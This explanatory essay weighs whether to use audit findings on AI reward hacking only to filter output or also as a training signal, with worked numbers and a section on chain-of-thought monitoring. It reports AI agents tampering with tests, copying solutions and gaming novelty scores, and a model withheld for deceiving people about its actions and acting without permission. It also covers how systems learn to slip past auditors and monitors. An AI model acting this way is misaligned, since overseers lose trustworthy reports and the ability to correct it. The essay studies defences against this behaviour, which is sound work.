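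A leaderboard, which ranks AI systems by test score, can discount individual attempts at a task. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a ranking of agents that write software. Since August 2026, the company has checked passing attempts for reward hacking and scored flagged ones as zero. On Terminal-Bench, one of the index's three tests, a Claude agent reads every command the tested agent ran, along with the task's tests and reference solution. It flags an attempt if the tested agent tampered with the tests, copied the solution, found the answer online or gave a required number it never computed. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then does the work itself keeps its score.

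Such a discount can be large. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit of a different test, SWE-bench Pro, by Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions. If a leaderboard scored those attempts as zero, a pass rate of 60% would fall to about 22%. That may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without looking anything up.

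Scoring a hack as zero corrects the ranking but is a weak deterrent. An agent that can't solve a task gets zero whether it fails honestly or the judge catches it hacking, so it loses nothing by trying the hack. Terminal-Bench's organisers have a harsher penalty for developers who cheat. The *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that they removed one company's agent from the ranking because its program contained encrypted solutions.

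Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of attempts that passed and then lost their score, which may embarrass some developers. This share leaves out hacks in attempts that failed anyway, so it measures how much hacking would have inflated the scores, but not how often agents tried to hack.

The broadest filter is to withhold a whole system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before each new stage of development and use, and mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the company did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. A developer could likewise withhold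 a research system that games novelty scores, though this would also withhold its sound papers.

### 1,000 papers with and without training

Suppose a system writes 1,000 papers in a week, 200 of them gamed. Auditors examine them all, with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and the developer publishes every paper they don't flag. Now suppose the developer also trains the system on the findings. This halves the number of gamed papers, but those that remain are mostly of kinds the auditors tend to miss, so the detection rate falls to 0.3.

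| | Filter only | Filter after training on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed papers written | 200 | 100 |
| Gamed papers flagged | 160 | 30 |
| Sound papers flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Total flags | 240 | 120 |
| Gamed papers published | 40 | 70 |
| Sound papers published | 720 | 810 |
| Gamed share of published papers | 5.3% | 8.0% |

The system games half as often, yet readers get more gamed papers than before. The developer could easily mistake this for a success because the number of flags has halved. Someone who still believed that the detection rate was 0.8 would estimate the number of gamed papers as

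1,000 × (0.12 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 29

The true number is 100. The same mistake would lead the developer to think that less than 1% of the published papers were gamed.

The fall to 0.3 is an assumption, and the outcome of the comparison depends heavily on how large the fall is. A large fall is plausible, given how much accuracy the judge lost in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment.

### How much detection can training afford to lose?

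Before training, there is one gamed paper for every four sound ones. Afterwards there is one for every nine, so gamed papers are 2.25 times rarer relative to sound ones. The share of gamed papers that auditors miss can therefore also grow by a factor of 2.25 before readers are worse off. The break-even is

1 − d after training = 2.25 × (1 − d before training)

The false alarm rate cancels as long as training doesn't change it. If the original detection rate is 0.8, training helps as long as d, the detection rate after training, stays above 0.55. The share of gamed papers that auditors miss can therefore rise from 20% to just under 45% before training stops helping.

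| Detection rate before training | Gamed share of published papers, filter only | Training helps if the detection rate stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.7% | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 7.7% | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 10.0% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | Any rate, even zero |

Keeping audit findings out of training is more valuable when the audit detects more of the gamed papers. If auditors initially catch only half of them and training on the findings halves the gaming, training is the better choice even if the auditors never catch another gamed paper. The LLM auditor in Luo and colleagues' experiment had a detection rate of 0.47 when it saw only the paper, so on these assumptions a developer would lose little by training on its findings. With the logs and code, its detection rate was 0.78, so the developer would lose much more.

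The break-even point also depends on how well the training works. If training cut the number of gamed papers from 200 to fewer than 48, the published papers would improve even if the auditors caught none of those that remained.

The numbers of sound and gamed papers matter too, not only the gamed share. In the example, training adds 90 sound papers and 30 gamed ones to what the developer publishes each week. Someone who thinks a gamed paper does less than three times as much harm as a sound one does good should prefer the training, even though it raises the gamed share. That judgment may be reasonable for papers on label smoothing, but it is much harder to defend for papers that a developer uses to decide whether an AI agent is safe to release.

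### The case for each policy

Using audit findings only as a filter keeps the measurement reliable and makes mistakes easier to contain. The agent that audited submission 284 wrongly concluded that four OpenAI models didn't exist. In a filter, that mistake could delay one paper until a person checked it, but as a training signal it could teach the system to avoid new models in all its later work. A developer can also replace a bad filter quickly, whereas the effects of bad training remain in the model's parameters.

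But a filter doesn't remove the cause of the gaming. The imaginary system still earns its novelty reward when it writes a paper, and if it keeps learning from that reward, the gaming will probably grow. With 400 gamed papers a week instead of 200, the same filter would pass 80 of them along with 540 sound ones, and 12.9% of the published papers would be gamed. In the original example, the filter also blocks 240 papers a week, a third of them sound, and the developer pays to produce and audit them all.

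Training has another advantage, which is that it can reduce gaming even in papers that nobody audits. The example assumes that auditors examine every paper, but the 50 imaginary reviewers can audit only 83 a week. If the developer publishes the other 917 unread, the filter lowers the gamed share from 20% to just 19%. Training that halves the gaming lowers the share to about 10%, however poor the audits become. The developer could instead publish only papers that have passed an audit, which keeps the share at 5.3% but leaves about 63 papers a week.

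The argument for training on audit findings is strong when a system publishes thousands of unaudited papers, provided that a few audits can halve the gaming. Using the findings only as a filter makes more sense when the developer can audit everything it releases and a single gamed paper could do serious harm.

### How a filter can shape the system anyway

A filter also puts selection pressure on the system if the developer keeps making new versions until one passes. Suppose that of every 100 versions, 80 game in ways the auditors notice, ten game in ways they miss, and ten hardly game at all. The developer tries versions at random and releases the first to pass. The audit lowers the chance of releasing a version that games from 90% to 50%. But the auditors can't catch the gaming in any version that passes, so repeating the same audit after release wouldn't detect it.

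This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. Choosing one of 16 versions gives the developer at most as much information as four yes-or-no answers, while training on the verdicts for 1,000 papers can use up to 1,000. Still, the pressure accumulates over many releases, and developers usually read the audit report, change whatever seems to have caused the failure and submit the new version to the same audit.

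OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra could lead to this kind of selection. According to the report that thezvi quotes, the company hopes to create later GPT-6 models by training the same base model with more reinforcement learning. If OpenAI judges each candidate with the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, the model it releases may be better behaved, or may only do better on those tests.

Terminal-Bench's organisers plan to publish their judge so that developers can check their agents before submitting them. This is fair to honest developers, who can find and remove accidental violations, but it also lets a less honest developer test 50 versions in private and submit the one the judge rates best. A developer who runs an internal filter can limit this problem by recording every attempt, so that whoever approves the release knows how many the system took to pass.

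Audit findings can also influence training, even if the developer never uses them as a reward. If the developer trains its next model on the current model's published papers, which the audit has filtered, the new model learns from whatever got past the auditors.

### Evidence that graders never see

A developer can also train on some kinds of evidence and withhold others from training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out guidelines for the documentation the company thinks a developer should have before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that, under one guideline, automated graders should not see a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, because models could otherwise learn to evade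 the monitors that read it. The guidelines also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment.

The grader can penalise a hack it detects in the model's actions, while the monitor checks the reasoning for plans to cheat. Baker and colleagues' result is a good reason not to have the grader penalise those plans too.

A developer of research systems could similarly give the training judge only the paper and code, and reserve the planning notes and reasoning for auditors. The judge would then miss some gaming. It would probably miss too much if the developer withheld the code as well, given how badly Luo and colleagues' LLM did with only the paper.

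Keeping evidence separate takes care. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models, and Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its own. Redwood Research's *A review of Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion that the exposure probably did little damage, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the extra concern the discovery would otherwise have caused.

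It is hard to prove that evidence is still reliable once it has been used in training. Some doubt remains after OpenAI's tests because they couldn't rule out small or rare effects. Access to the reasoning might have changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time. A model that used to mention a harmful goal in one run in 1,000 might have stopped mentioning it, and the published tests wouldn't necessarily show the change.

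Hiding the reasoning from graders offers only partial protection. Redwood Research points out that rewarding a model's outputs can also change its reasoning, and that newer models may inherit unreliable reasoning when developers train them on older models' outputs. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can make a model's chain of thought more controllable. Pachocki expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chain of thought, though the paper acknowledges that the measures behind this forecast are imperfect. Even so, a developer who hides planning notes from the judge should still check periodically that the notes describe what the system actually did.

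### Splitting the audits

Most developers will probably want some of the benefits of both policies. They could use one auditor's findings for training and have another decide what to release, without sharing the second auditor's findings with the first. In the 1,000-paper example, this works better than a filter alone if the release auditor's detection rate stays above 0.55. About 4.7% of published papers would be gamed at a rate of 0.6.

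Using a second LLM may not be enough, because even the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training lost 30–34% of their accuracy. If the release auditor's detection rate fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 0.8 to between 0.53 and 0.56, which is close to the break-even rate. Choosing auditors that rely on different evidence would be safer. For example, an LLM that reads code could supply the training signal, while people who test the claims on new data decide on release.

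Outside auditors can help keep the two roles separate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish one report on whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, and another that covers whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI can request the removal of confidential details, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Even a fully independent assessor can't keep a finding out of training once the developer has read it, so the agreement would also have to restrict how the developer uses the results.

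Another option is to rotate audit methods, perhaps checking settings files in one quarter, searching for prior art in the next and testing claims on new data after that. A system that has learned to get past one method then faces another. But the number of good methods is limited, and some will miss the same kinds of gaming. Rotation also makes gaming hard to track over time, because a fall in flags could be due to the change of method.

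Saved research artifacts help with this last problem. When Artificial Analysis adopted a version of Terminal-Bench with stricter checks, it applied them to the saved output of earlier attempts instead of running every agent again. A developer who introduces a new audit method can likewise run it on last year's papers and compare both years' results under the same method.

The developer can also hold back a random share of papers from training. This does little good if the same auditor examines both groups, so the held-out papers need a more thorough audit than the rest. OpenAI monitors its agents in a comparable way. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that passes the first automated screen gets a further review, which can show what the screen missed.

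A small sample of this kind would quickly expose the problem in the 1,000-paper example. After training, 880 papers pass the routine audit each week, so a 5% sample contains 44. A developer who still trusted the old detection rate would expect these weekly samples to include less than one gamed paper every three weeks. If the thorough audit catches every gamed paper in the sample, it will find three or four in the first week.

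The developer then has to decide what to do with those three or four papers. Withdrawing them, delaying a release or going back to an earlier version of the system does little to weaken the thorough audit. Training on them may remove a few more faults, but the system could start learning to get past this audit too. A developer who wants to train on the findings should first have another good audit method ready.
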